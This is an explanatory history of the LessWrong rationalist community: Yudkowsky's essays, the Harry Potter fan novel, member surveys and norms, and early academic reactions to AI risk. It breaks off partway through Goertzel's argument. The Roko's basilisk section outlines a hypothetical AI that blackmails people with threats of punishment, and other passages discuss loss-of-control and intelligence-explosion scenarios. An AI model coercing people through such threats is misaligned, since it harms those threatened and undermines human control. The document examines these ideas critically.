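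Another series is about words. Astronomers know Pluto's size, shape and orbit, yet people still ask whether it is really a planet. Yudkowsky argued that once these facts are known, there is nothing left to find out about Pluto, and that the question only feels open because of how the brain sorts things into categories. He treated several old philosophical problems the same way, including free will.

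He also defended reductionism, the view that complicated things are nothing more than their parts. An engineer may describe an aeroplane by its wings and a physicist by its particles, but both are describing the same aeroplane, and the wings do not exist in addition to the particles.

### From reasoning to AI

These lessons lead towards the Institute's argument, because if a mind is also made of ordinary parts, a machine could in principle think as well as a person, or better. Yudkowsky's posts on evolution describe how natural selection produced eyes and wings while working nothing like a human designer. It favours whatever leaves more copies of genes, but it produced people who want friendship, music and contraception. Yudkowsky used this to explain why human values are so complex, a claim his case about AI depended on.

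Yudkowsky wrote a long series on quantum physics, in which he argued that the "many-worlds" interpretation was clearly the best one, although physicists disagreed about it. In this interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens. He drew the lesson that a careful reasoner can sometimes get ahead of the scientific profession. His readers needed some lesson like this to worry about a danger that few AI researchers then took seriously, but it is risky to teach because people who are wrong can use it just as easily.

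Bayes' theorem supports the case for AI risk less than the essays might suggest. The cancer problem has a definite answer because researchers can get its three figures by counting women, and Yudkowsky listed the three studies that would do this. Nobody can do such studies of an event that has never happened, so anyone who applies the theorem to extinction by AI has to start from a guess. Two people who reason perfectly from different guesses can still reach very different conclusions, so a reader could accept everything in the Sequences about probability and still doubt the case for AI risk.

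### How members used the essays

LessWrong's welcome message recommended the main series of essays to every newcomer. It said the series looked daunting and listed shorter posts that needed no preparation. It also said that members would often refer to the essays in passing, and suggested the site's wiki for looking up unfamiliar terms.

Members habitually linked a phrase to the essay it came from, so that two or three words could stand for a whole argument. "Belief in belief", for example, means thinking that it is good to believe something without actually expecting it to be true. The idea came from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, but many members knew it from Yudkowsky. Other terms came from later posts or from the members themselves:

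- "Updating" is changing how confident you are because of new evidence.
- "Inferential distance" is the number of steps between what your listener already knows and what you want to explain.
- An "ugh field" surrounds a subject that a person avoids thinking about because it has become unpleasant.
- "Tapping out" is leaving an argument without conceding it.
- "Phyg" is the word "cult" with each letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet. Members used it so that search engines would not connect the site with cults.

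Of the nearly 1,200 people who answered the site's 2012 survey, about a quarter had read almost all of the Sequences and more than half had read roughly half or more, but 8% had never heard of them. People who fill in a long survey are probably keener than those who don't, so visitors as a whole had likely read less.

Some members read the essays together. A commenter on *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* reported that another member had hosted an online chat about the essay, that a transcript was on the wiki, and that a similar chat was planned for the following week. From 2011, volunteers reposted the old essays one at a time for new discussion, and local meetup groups discussed them in person.

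In March 2015 MIRI, as the Institute was now called, published the essays as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. According to LessWrong's entry on the book, it contains 333 essays and buyers could choose what to pay. Rob Bensinger of MIRI had rearranged the posts into six parts and rewritten a few passages. An online group then worked through the book in instalments. A reader wrote an abridged version for people who found the book too long, partly to "serve as a common reference point".

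### Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

Yudkowsky also reached many people who would never have started on 333 essays. Between 2010 and 2015 he published a free novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, online chapter by chapter. The article on the novel in Fanlore, an encyclopedia of fan culture, describes a Harry who grew up in a loving academic home and is fascinated by science. When he learns that he is a wizard, he starts to investigate magic scientifically. The story also raises the question of why wizards never went to space. By the end Harry is planning to make everyone immortal, a goal the Extropians would have supported.

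Readers treated the plot as a puzzle to solve before the next chapter came out. One *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread* on LessWrong drew 883 comments, including theories about what had really happened in particular scenes. When the story ended, fans held a party in Berkeley where Yudkowsky answered questions. LessWrong's index *HPMOR (discussion & meta)* lists that session and a book of fan fiction based on HPMOR.

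The novel brought in many members. In the 2012 survey, 22% of respondents said they had found LessWrong through it, about the same share as had been there since Overcoming Bias. These readers were younger than the rest, with an average age of 24.5 against 28.7, and more of them were students (52% against 37%). The novel also seems to have attracted a less male audience than the blog. In the 2011 survey, it accounted for 33% of the women but only 17% of the men, though the number of women was small. *Poll method of recruitment* pointed out that such answers don't explain how people found the novel or the blog in the first place.

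These figures are for readers and don't show how much money the novel brought the Institute. There is better evidence that some of its readers became important later. Oliver Habryka wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a report on proposed grants, that a substantial number of the community's "top people" had entered through the novel, including some of the people awarding the grants. He belonged to this community and ran LessWrong, so he was well placed to know but hardly neutral. *Read the Sequences*, addressed to newer effective altruists who found the material weird, likewise credits the essays and the novel with bringing in many people who did valuable work.

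Emmett Shear, whom the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, chose as interim chief executive in 2023, briefly held the post. According to 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Emmett Shear Was Minor Character in HPMOR*, he had read the chapters as they came out, and his name appears in the story as a birthday present. He accepted Yudkowsky's argument about AI, but put the chance of doom between 5% and 50%. He is only one reader, and he might well have met the argument elsewhere.

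Habryka recommended spending $28,000 on copies of the novel for about 650 contestants at two mathematics olympiads, or roughly $43 each. He reasoned that the students were very able and had not yet made their big decisions in life, and that the novel shows a mind forming hypotheses and dropping them when they fail. Critics on the EA Forum replied that a movement devoted to careful evidence had offered very little here, and none showing that this novel would do more good than other books or other uses of the money. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which handled the fund's grants, did not pay for the books. Scott Alexander, one of LessWrong's best-known writers, later turned down a similar plan for students in Bangalore. In a passage reproduced on the fan wiki's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* page, he agreed that a surprising number of people arrive through the novel, but remembered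 how angry others had been at the idea of spending charity money on fan fiction.

In *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, the anonymous blogger su3su2u1 gave the story 1.5 stars out of five but praised some of Yudkowsky's changes to the original books, such as a magical ban on writing down powerful spells.

### How original and how sound the essays are

Yudkowsky cited sources for only some of the essays, so readers could easily misjudge how much of the material was his own. Muehlhauser (2012), who was then running the Institute, tried to correct this in *Eliezer's sequences and mainstream academia* by matching the essays with earlier academic work. The posts on evolution mostly cover what any good textbook does, and those on biases follow Kahneman and his colleagues. The conclusion about free will is "compatibilism", the old view that people can be free even if physical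 causes determine everything they do. Muehlhauser also found that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had published a very similar theory of decision-making several years before Yudkowsky, who apparently did not know about it.

Yudkowsky was annoyed, and said in the comments on Muehlhauser's post, *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, that he had credited the standard science and never claimed it as his own. He also said that there is so much philosophy that one can find a forerunner for almost any conclusion, and that most of the substance lies in the arguments and in what one does with the result. A reader had already posted on Twitter that the Sequences were mostly unoriginal. Muehlhauser answered that he had not said this, and added a line to his post saying that most of the content probably was original.

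Yudkowsky's point is strongest for the decision theory. Another commenter noted that Spohn had tried and failed to give a good argument for cooperating with a similar reasoner in a one-off dilemma, because he lacked the idea of two people running the same decision procedure. Yudkowsky's point is weaker for free will, where the essays reach a standard position and hardly discuss the standard objections to it. Either way, it is fine for a teacher to borrow ideas, but a reader who met them only on LessWrong might never learn that experts had argued about them for decades.

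One commenter on Muehlhauser's post made this complaint. He wrote that only a slim majority of the relevant philosophers accept compatibilism and that none of them would call the question settled, yet LessWrong treated it as solved because of a few blog posts. He thought overconfidence was a more likely explanation than superior insight. A member replied that he had worked the matter out for himself in junior high school. He also gave the philosophers' views little weight because he thought many of them got Newcomb's problem wrong. In this puzzle, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box, which holds a thousand dollars. Most LessWrong members would take only the closed box, while most specialists in decision theory would take both. The member said he would rather trust informed people with high IQs who took one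 box, a standard that excludes experts who disagree with most LessWrong members about the puzzle.

Members knew that this could look strange to outsiders. Another commenter, who helped run a meetup, guessed that half the newcomers would hear that the group got most of its ideas from one website and think they had met "some wacko internet cult", and only some of them came back.

Sheon Han, a writer who discovered the essays in 2015 but never joined the community, later made a more sympathetic version of the charge. In *Rat Traps*, he described the early appeal of essays in which ideas fell "like dominos", and he thought the community's best writers were good at passing on knowledge. By 2024 he was tired of them. He complained of worn-out jargon, a short list of approved books and bloggers who mostly cited one another, and thought the community was turning into a fandom rather than a cult.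 Much of his criticism is about later imitators, but he traced the lecturing manner to Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky had conceded part of this by 2015. In the preface to *Rationality*, he listed five mistakes, one of which was speaking so openly about how stupid he found some ideas. In 2009 he had wondered whether the world needed some people who openly despised homeopathy, but he now worried more about building communities that meet unpopular outside views with mockery. He thought his largest mistake was teaching the theory of good thinking when the hard part is practising it. He also said he had chosen grand, abstract examples and written too much about belief and too little about action.

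Some of the science in the essays has held up better than the rest. The mathematics of probability is still sound, and neglect of base rates, the doctors' error, is easy to reproduce. In the post on priming, Yudkowsky reported what textbooks then taught about how a passing word or image affects later behaviour. Several famous priming experiments failed when other psychologists repeated them in the 2010s.

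It is less clear whether the reading made anyone more rational. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell doubted that it did. The 2012 survey included four questions designed to catch common errors of reasoning. People who had been there since Overcoming Bias got 74% of them right, compared with 64% for those who came through the novel and 66% for everyone else. The first group had probably read the most, but they had also liked this sort of puzzle enough to stay for at least three years, which could itself explain their higher score.

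## 2009 to 2017: who belonged to LessWrong and how it was run

Yudkowsky opened LessWrong in early March 2009. The site described itself as a "community blog devoted to refining the art of human rationality", according to the EA Forum's article on it. Anyone could register and comment, and members could publish essays once other readers had approved of enough of their writing. Yudkowsky asked everyone not to mention the Singularity or AGI until the end of April, because he wanted to establish the site as a place to discuss reasoning before those topics could dominate it.

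The evidence about who belonged to LessWrong is unusually good because members surveyed one another in most years. Scott Alexander, who wrote on the site as Yvain, ran the surveys from 2009 to 2014, and another member ran a longer one in 2016.

### Who answered the surveys

The first survey, in 2009, had 166 respondents, of whom only about 3% were women. The later ones were much larger:

| Survey | Respondents | Mean age | Women | Students | Atheists | Libertarians | Came through the Harry Potter novel |
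|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 27.2 | 8% | 43% | 83% | 32% | 18% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 27.8 | 10% | 41% | 83% | 30% | 22% |
| 2013 | 1,636 | 27.4 | 10% | 40% | 79% | 27% | 24% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 27.7 | 12% | 37% | 80% | 25% | 26% |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 28.1 | 16% | 31% | – | – | – |

*2012 survey results*, Alexander's report, has the fullest description of LessWrong's members. About 55% of respondents lived in the United States and 85% were non-Hispanic white. The most common occupation by far was practical computing (29%), followed by mathematics (9%) and engineering (8%). Only 39 people, or 3%, worked on AI. A bachelor's degree was the highest qualification for 37%, a master's for 16% and a doctorate for 6%. Another 28% had only finished high school, but many of these were probably still at university.

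The members were more politically mixed than the Extropians, most of whom were libertarians. In the 2012 survey, 36% chose "liberal", 30% "libertarian", 28% "socialist" and 3% "conservative". In 2014, Alexander renamed the socialist option "social democratic" but kept its definition, and it became the most popular answer, at 39%. Longer-standing members were more likely to be libertarians, probably because Overcoming Bias had attracted libertarians. Only 29 people (2%) described themselves in 2014 as "neoreactionaries", who want to replace democracy with something closer to monarchy, although LessWrong had a reputation for harbouring them.

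In 2012, 62% of respondents were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. The figure was 24% in a survey of 931 people, mainly academic philosophers and their graduate students.

Between 2011 and 2014, the share of LessWrong members who had been there since Overcoming Bias fell from 28% to 14%. By 2014, links on other sites and the Harry Potter fan novel had each brought in more members than Overcoming Bias had. In 2012, the sites that brought in the most people were Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and the blog *Common Sense Atheism*, with 20 people each.

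All these figures come from people who chose to fill in a long questionnaire. Nearly half of the 2012 respondents had never written anything on the site. About 600 had commented at least once, while another member counted 1,390 accounts with ten or more comments, so the survey missed most of the people who had ever been active. Alexander knew people who could "plausibly be described as focusing their lives around the community" and had never taken the survey. Some of them hardly read the site because they met other members in person. Turnover was also high, and more than half of the respondents had not taken part the year before.

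This makes it risky to read much into year-to-year changes. The share of women jumped in 2016, for example, but that year's survey was aimed at readers of many related blogs. Among respondents who still counted themselves active on LessWrong or in its meetups, 13% were women (66 of 491), only slightly more than in 2014.

Members argued most about the IQ scores they reported, which averaged 146 in 2009, 140 in 2011 and 139 in 2012. Outsiders made fun of these averages. Alexander defended them by citing the average score on the SAT, the American university entrance test. It was 1,486 out of 1,600, which one conversion table equated to an IQ of 144. A commenter pointed out that the table only worked for tests taken before 1994, and that by the 2012 percentiles the score corresponded to an IQ of about 128. The average on an online IQ test was 126. In 2013 Alexander looked only at the 101 people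 who named a reputable test, and again got an average of 139. But only about a third of respondents gave an IQ, and people with high scores are more likely to remember them and want to report them. Members were surely well above average in intelligence, but probably by less than they reported.

### What members expected from AI

Respondents' median guess for the date of the Singularity moved from 2067 in 2009 to 2080 in 2011 and 2089 in 2013. These dates were later than Vinge's and those in Yudkowsky's plan of 2000. They also don't fit the common complaint that futurists always expect technology to rescue them just before they would have died, because half of the 2011 respondents were 25 or younger, and a 25-year-old could expect to live until about 2061.

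From 2011 to 2014 Alexander also asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Someone who knew only the Singularity Institute's writings would expect the answer to be AI. It never was:

| Survey | Engineered pandemic | Unfriendly AI | Rank of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 17.8% | 16.5% | second |
| 2012 | 23.0% | 13.5% | third |
| 2013 | 22.8% | 14.2% | third |
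| 2014 | 20.6% | 16.2% | second |

Environmental collapse received slightly more votes than AI in 2012 and 2013. In 2012, almost a third of respondents chose pandemics, counting both natural and engineered ones.

The wording of the question may have reduced the vote for AI. About half of those who gave a date for the Singularity expected it close to 2100 or later, so they could consider AI the greatest danger overall and still choose a pandemic for this century. A disease that killed 95% of people might also leave enough survivors to rebuild, which makes it a smaller disaster in Bostrom's sense than an AI that killed everyone. Even so, most members had plainly not just adopted Yudkowsky's priorities. One commenter on the 2011 results thought they looked bad for the Institute, since 38.5% of respondents had read at least three quarters of the Sequences but only 16.5% named AI. Another replied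 that if 83.5% had named it, people would have called that groupthink.

Respondents were not especially pessimistic by Bostrom's standards. In 2012, they gave humanity an average 71% chance of reaching 2100 without such a disaster, and the median was 80%. They were also unsure about the other transhumanist hopes. The median chance they gave of someone frozen today being revived was 8%. Only 44 had signed up for cryonics, though another 178 said they wanted to but kept putting it off.

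Few members gave money to prevent a disaster with AI. In 2012, the 961 people who answered gave an average of $309 a year to the Singularity Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality, a related charity that taught reasoning skills. That comes to about $297,000 in total, but at least three quarters of them gave nothing. Many were students, and the median income was $35,000. In 2013, those who called themselves effective altruists gave the two charities an average of $800, compared with $53 for everybody else.

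Members thought more highly of the cause than their donations suggest. In 2014 they rated their agreement with MIRI's mission at 3.9 out of 5 on average, and MIRI's effectiveness at 3.2. The lower score for effectiveness suggests that some members agreed about the danger but doubted that MIRI was the right place to donate.

### Karma and the other norms

SL4 had depended on Yudkowsky to decide what was worth reading. On LessWrong, readers mostly did this themselves by voting each post and comment up or down. A member's "karma" was the sum of the votes they received. Members needed 20 points to publish in the main section, where every vote counted ten times, while a less formal Discussion section had lower requirements. Yudkowsky encouraged people to downvote, arguing in April 2009 that good online communities die because their members are too polite to defend them against fools.

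The site's welcome message told newcomers that a run of downvotes often meant they were missing an important point, rather than that people disagreed with them, and that they could ask for an explanation. Later the site deducted karma from members who replied to heavily downvoted comments, to discourage pointless arguments. In 2012, 16% of members disapproved of this "troll toll", 15% approved, and almost a third had never heard of it.

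Karma worked well for hiding nonsense, but a small number of people held most of it. In 2012 the average was 1,078 points and the median was 4.5. Votes were also anonymous, so members could use them to punish opponents. In 2014 a moderator banned someone for downvoting everything that certain people had written.

Members were supposed to say how sure they were, preferably with a number, and others would ask for one if it was missing. The aim was to become well calibrated, so that things they were 70% sure of would be true 70% of the time. Alexander tested this in the surveys, with mixed results. In 2012 he asked members what year Thomas Bayes was born, to within 20 years, and how confident they were in their answer. People who were about 50% sure were right only 17% of the time. He called the results "atrocious", and about 210 long-standing members did no better than the rest.

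A commenter objected that one question can't measure calibration, since anybody will seem overconfident on a question that is harder than it looks. In 2013 members again looked poorly calibrated on a single question, about the population of Europe. For 2014 Alexander used ten questions. On average, people expected to get 4.79 right and got 4.40, a fairly small error. Among 127 members with at least 1,000 karma, the averages were 4.98 and 4.83. People with very high test scores were about equally accurate, so the site may have attracted well-calibrated people rather than trained them.

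Arguing against your own side was harder to enforce, so members encouraged it with praise. They admired "steelmanning", which is building the best version of an opponent's case before answering it. For years the site's most upvoted post was a long criticism of the Singularity Institute. In the 2011 survey thread, one person was shocked that so many prominent contributors disagreed with Yudkowsky, and others replied that they would have trusted the site less if everyone had agreed. One commenter was less satisfied, because the average member put the probability of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics above 50%, and he doubted that many of them could name the alternatives. In 2012 people who could solve the basic equation of quantum mechanics gave it 54%, and those who couldn't gave it 51%. This suggests that most members had taken the view from Yudkowsky's essays, though they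 held it less confidently than he did.

The norm against party politics came from a 2007 essay in which Yudkowsky called politics "the mind-killer". He argued that people treat political arguments as soldiers and so defend every argument on their own side, and he advised writers not to use examples from current politics when others would do. Someone who broke the norm could expect downvotes and a link to the essay, but there was no outright ban.

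It kept most party quarrels off the site, but members' opinions still clustered along the usual political lines. In the 2013 survey, people who supported feminism also tended to want a higher minimum wage (a correlation of 0.39, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Those who wanted higher taxes were more confident that humans were warming the climate (0.34), even though the cause of warming is a question of fact. The survey report said members were "doing terribly" at avoiding factional politics.

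Members also tried to make it easy to admit a mistake. The software let them retract a comment by striking it through, which left it readable, and a frank admission usually earned upvotes. In the discussion of *2012 survey results*, for example, a member suggested that the people most opposed to the troll toll would be the trolls themselves. Another checked the data, using low karma as the sign of a troll, and found no such pattern. The first member withdrew the claim in the same thread. Members had little at stake in that question, and it is much harder to know how often they changed their minds about things that mattered to them, such as whether to give a tenth of their income to MIRI.

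### Meetups and shared houses

Local groups began meeting soon after the site opened. The share of survey respondents who had been to a meetup rose from 23% in 2011 to 32% in 2014, but only about one in ten went regularly. At meetups, people discussed essays, played board games and practised what they had read. In one game, "paranoid debating", a group tries to agree on an estimate of an obscure number while one member secretly tries to mislead the others.

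The largest groups were in the San Francisco Bay Area and New York, where some members rented houses together. Visitors could stay in these houses, and meetups were held there. The surveys don't show how many people lived this way. In 2014, 29% of respondents had roommates, but many respondents were students, so most of these roommates were probably ordinary flatmates.

Better figures exist for friendships and relationships. In 2014, 7% of respondents said they spent time with other members "all the time" and another 13% "sometimes". Eighty-two had dated someone they met through the community, up from 53 the year before. Members were more open than most people to having several partners at once. In 2012, 13% preferred this, including 24% of the 107 with at least 1,000 karma.

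Most respondents read LessWrong for about a quarter of an hour a day. A much smaller number found their friends, their home and sometimes their partner through it, and a few of these also worked for the Singularity Institute. People in this smaller group had much more to lose by falling out with each other. They were also the members journalists usually met, since casual readers gave a journalist little to describe.

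### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a member called Roko posted an argument that a future Friendly AI might punish people who had known about it and not done enough to bring it into existence. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A Friendly AI would prevent an enormous number of deaths, so every day of delay before it exists is very costly.
2. It would therefore prefer people in the past to have worked harder and donated more.
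3. It can't reach back in time, but people in the past can try to predict what it will do. If they expect it to punish anyone who knew how important it was and didn't help, they have a reason to help.
4. So it has a reason to be the kind of AI that carries out the punishment, perhaps on simulated copies of people who have already died.
5. The threat works only on someone who has thought of it, so hearing the argument puts you in danger.

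The last step gave the idea its name, after the mythical beast that kills with a look.

Roko's argument is related to Newcomb's problem, except that the person predicts the AI's choice. It depends on the idea that being a certain kind of agent can be worthwhile even when the action itself no longer gains you anything. Members who would take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, 61% of respondents in 2012, already accepted this idea.

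The argument is still weak. Once the AI exists, punishing people would use resources without changing what they had already done. Nobody alive today can predict a superintelligence with anything like the accuracy that Newcomb's problem assumes. Someone who firmly ignores such threats gives the AI no reason to make them. An AI that tortured people for not donating would also not be Friendly, and other AIs could punish the opposite behaviour.

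Yudkowsky replied to Roko furiously, partly in capital letters. He called him an idiot and told him not to think in detail about superintelligences blackmailing him, saying that only such thinking could give them a motive to do so. He then deleted the post and banned the subject from the site. Roko removed his other posts and left.

Many members objected. The site was devoted to reasoning, but nobody was allowed to refute the argument there, so anyone frightened by it could not get help on the site. The deletion also made the idea look more dangerous than it was. One protester threatened to slightly raise existential risk each time a moderator deleted a comment. Another member wanted Alexander to ask about the affair in an annual survey, to show outsiders how many members disagreed with the decision. He didn't include the question, and there is still no count of how many objected.

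In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had never believed Roko's argument. He said he had deleted it because it resembled a larger class of ideas that might hurt the people who heard them and could not benefit anybody. He said he had also been indignant that someone who thought he had found such an idea would immediately publish it, and he acknowledged that he had handled the matter badly. His account is believable but doesn't entirely clear him, because his original reply granted that thinking about the threat in detail might make it real. He must therefore have thought that some version of the argument could work.

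The ban failed to keep people from hearing about the basilisk. RationalWiki, a site that criticises pseudoscience, published a long explanation of it. In July 2014 the online magazine Slate called it "the most terrifying thought experiment of all time", and the popular web comic xkcd included a joke about it that November. Yudkowsky lifted the ban in October 2015. The story appealed to journalists because it combined AI, donations, eternal torture and an angry founder. They often presented it as an example of what people on LessWrong believed, although hardly anyone could discuss it there for five years.

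The best evidence on how many took it seriously is the 2016 survey, which had a whole section on it. About 73% of those who answered knew the argument. Of these, nearly as many had read it on RationalWiki as in Roko's own post. Their opinions were as follows:

- 72% thought the argument was wrong.
- 23% thought it was correct in some sense, but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons.
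- 5%, or 75 people, thought it was correct. Eight of them also said that they didn't know what the argument was.

A few per cent of people will say yes to almost anything in a survey, so the true number of believers may be much smaller than 75. It could also be larger if some believers were embarrassed or skipped the question, but only eight people skipped the question of whether they had heard of the basilisk and then went on to the next section.

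More people feared the idea than believed it. About a fifth had felt some anxiety about it, including those who said they worried about everything. For most of them it passed quickly. Of the 1,518 people who said how long they had ever worried, 93 (6%) said a day or more, 13 said a month or more, and four said years. People with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder were considerably more likely to have worried. The idea did hurt a few people badly, which supports part of Yudkowsky's case. The numbers may also be too low, since anyone who found the idea unbearable in 2010 could have left long before 2016.

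Some critics suspected that MIRI profited from fear of the basilisk. People who thought the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have given to MIRI, but their gifts came to $6,601, about 5% of the total and no more than their share of the respondents. The most common gift from people who had worried about the basilisk was only ten dollars. The most likely explanation is that people who worry about AI in general are more likely both to donate and to have worried about the basilisk.

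By 2016, many members were tired of the basilisk. In comments for the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, one called it "silly and mildly off-putting" but thought the Sequences too useful to throw away because of it. Another complained that its ridiculousness had kept people from thinking about more plausible ideas of the same kind.

### Decline and relaunch

Complaints that the site was getting worse began early. When Alexander asked for one-line descriptions of it in 2012, one person wrote "Dying", and another thought LessWrong was turning into "just another science forum". The number of respondents was still growing at that time, but the number who had ever published an essay in the main section barely changed, at 102 in 2012, 103 in 2013 and 102 in 2014.

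The EA Forum dates the decline from about 2013, when Yudkowsky turned mainly to fiction and Alexander started his own blog, Slate Star Codex. By 2015 the site had a fraction of its former activity. Yudkowsky had been writing his Harry Potter novel since 2010, so the fiction alone can't explain the timing. Losing Alexander probably mattered more. He was the most popular writer apart from Yudkowsky, and on his own blog he could write about politics without breaking LessWrong's norms. Other good writers could also leave for their own blogs, and each one who left gave the rest less reason to stay. Anonymous voting made the problem worse, especially after the member banned in 2014 came back under new names and kept downvoting.

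The community itself did not shrink. The 2016 survey, which its organiser advertised to readers of related blogs, got twice as many responses as Alexander's had in 2014. Of those who answered the question, 64% regularly read Slate Star Codex, 19% Yudkowsky's Facebook page and only 13% LessWrong. Members were still arguing about the same subjects, but in a dozen places, and newcomers had no obvious place to start. A 2017 survey for LessWrong drew only about 300 people.

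In late 2017 a full-time team relaunched the site as LessWrong 2.0, with new software. An open trial began that September. For the launch, the team published Yudkowsky's new book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, on the site chapter by chapter. The book is about when a person can reasonably expect to do better than the experts. Activity recovered and then held steady. The site, which had depended on a few gifted people writing in their spare time, now had paid staff to fix the software, deal with abusive voters and persuade writers to come back.

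## 2007 to 2012: how academics, AI researchers and journalists judged the groups

Most AI researchers who commented on the Singularity Institute's argument in these years thought the danger was remote, though few of them had studied the argument. Philosophers were more willing to discuss it. Critics in the humanities and the press often objected less to the argument than to the people who made it, whom they compared to a religious sect. Such criticism can be accurate regardless of how dangerous AI is.

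### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Horvitz was a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. Nobody from the Institute took part, though one member, Sebastian Thrun, had spoken at the first Singularity Summit.

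The members conferred by email and phone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the safety of genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman played down the parallel in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). The biologists had met during a moratorium on some of their research, because the field was moving so fast, whereas AI researchers often found their own progress disappointing.

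One of the panel's three subgroups considered whether people might lose control of AI. There was "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup wanted to tell the public how unlikely these were and to turn attention to nearer-term problems. A second subgroup discussed such problems, including malicious software that might learn about its victims and secretly act against them. The third considered legal and ethical questions, such as who should pay when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

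Horvitz and Selman reported that scientists were comfortable about the long term but gave almost no reasons. The slow pace of research suggests that powerful AI will arrive later, but not that it will be safe. Horvitz and Selman also recorded a shared wish for more research on how to verify what complex systems will do, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study how likely one was. The Institute could have agreed with both requests, but it disagreed with the panel about the odds of an intelligence explosion, and the report doesn't contain enough argument to settle that disagreement.

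The New York Times gave its readers a different impression in July 2009, when it covered the meeting under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". An academic book on the Singularity later reprinted the chairs' report, still labelled interim, as Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*. Horvitz went on to start a long-running study of AI's effects on society, which he traced back to the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. He and two other former panel members later called short-term and long-term concerns equally "critical" in Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), *Now, Later, and Lasting*.

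The Institute had a small success with the standard university textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google. The third edition, published in December 2009, discussed Good's ultraintelligent machine, Omohundro's chess robot and Yudkowsky's proposal for Friendly AI. Yudkowsky proposed that designers should build in friendliness from the start, while allowing for flaws in their own work and for a machine that changes as it learns. The discussion took up very little of the book's more than a thousand pages, and Russell and Norvig did not say that the danger was likely. But it introduced the idea to many students who would never have visited LessWrong.

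### Alexander Kruel's interviews

From 2011 to 2013, Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who wrote as XiXiDu, emailed questions about AI risk to people he considered experts and published the answers of those who agreed. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces his email and lists the interviews, which cover about three dozen people. Most worked on AI, but the list also includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman.

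Kruel asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, whether such an AI could quickly make itself vastly superhuman, and how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. He also asked whether anyone should work out how to make AI safe before building it. The early respondents included Brandon Rohrer, a roboticist at Sandia National Laboratories; Tim Finin, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland; Pat Hayes, who had worked for decades on how to represent common sense in logic; and Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the founders of AI research.

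| Researcher | Even chance of human-level AI | Vastly superhuman within five years of that | Extinction from badly done AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohrer | 2052 | under 1% | under 1% |
| Finin | in 100 years | 1% | 0.1% |
| Hayes | rejected the question | zero | zero |
| Nilsson | 2050 | 90% | 0.01% this century |

Shane Legg of DeepMind, at the other extreme, put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. He said the risk of extinction soon afterwards might be 5% or 50%, and named AI his greatest worry for the century.

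Hayes called the idea of extinction by AI "ludicrous". He said that a learning program becomes better informed but not more intelligent, and that a machine would have no feelings towards people or lust for power unless somebody built them in. Yudkowsky had made the second point himself in 2001. It is a good answer to films about angry robots, but not to Omohundro, whose chess robot had no such feelings either. William Uther, another respondent, came closer to the Institute's view. He expected trouble like that of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom follows his order and floods the house.

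An anonymous researcher raised a better objection. Many people with human-level intelligence had worked on AI for a long time without building a human-level mind, so why should one human-level machine do much better at improving itself? Someone from the Institute might reply that a machine could run faster or make thousands of copies of itself. In that case the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on the available computing power as well as the machine's cleverness.

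Nilsson's answers puzzled readers on LessWrong because he thought a jump to superhuman ability was very likely but extinction was almost impossible. He had defined human-level AI as AI that could do about 80% of human jobs, so he may have been thinking of very productive machines that still did what people wanted.

These answers can't show what share of AI researchers were worried. In the first batch, up to eleven people declined to answer or didn't want their answers published. Marvin Minsky, the first person Kruel wrote to, never replied. The wording was also a problem. Kruel defined "badly done" AI as self-modifying AI that was not "provably non-dangerous", which built the Institute's proposed solution into the question. Paul Christiano, who later became a leading AI safety researcher, warned in the comments that such questions might make researchers less willing to listen to serious arguments.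 The reception on LessWrong probably discouraged them too. One researcher remarked that he had answered as asked, and now "they think I'm an idiot".

Someone edited the wiki page *Interview series on risks from AI* to call the series "unreflective, poorly thought-out". Kruel objected that he had twice asked LessWrong for help with the questions and changed them both times. The final version was better because it replaced "human-level" with "roughly as good as humans" at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, which was easier for a researcher to picture.

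### Goertzel and the "scary idea"

Ben Goertzel, who had recently been the Institute's director of research, wrote the fullest criticism by an AI researcher. In autumn 2010 he wrote a blog post about his OpenCog project, and readers told him they hoped the project would fail so that he didn't kill everybody. One wrote that going ahead without being certain of safety was "committing the Holocaust".

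Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, set out to answer them. He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity. What he called the scary idea was the stronger claim that anyone who built an advanced AGI without first proving it safe would very probably do so. He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for this, so he put one together himself:

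1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
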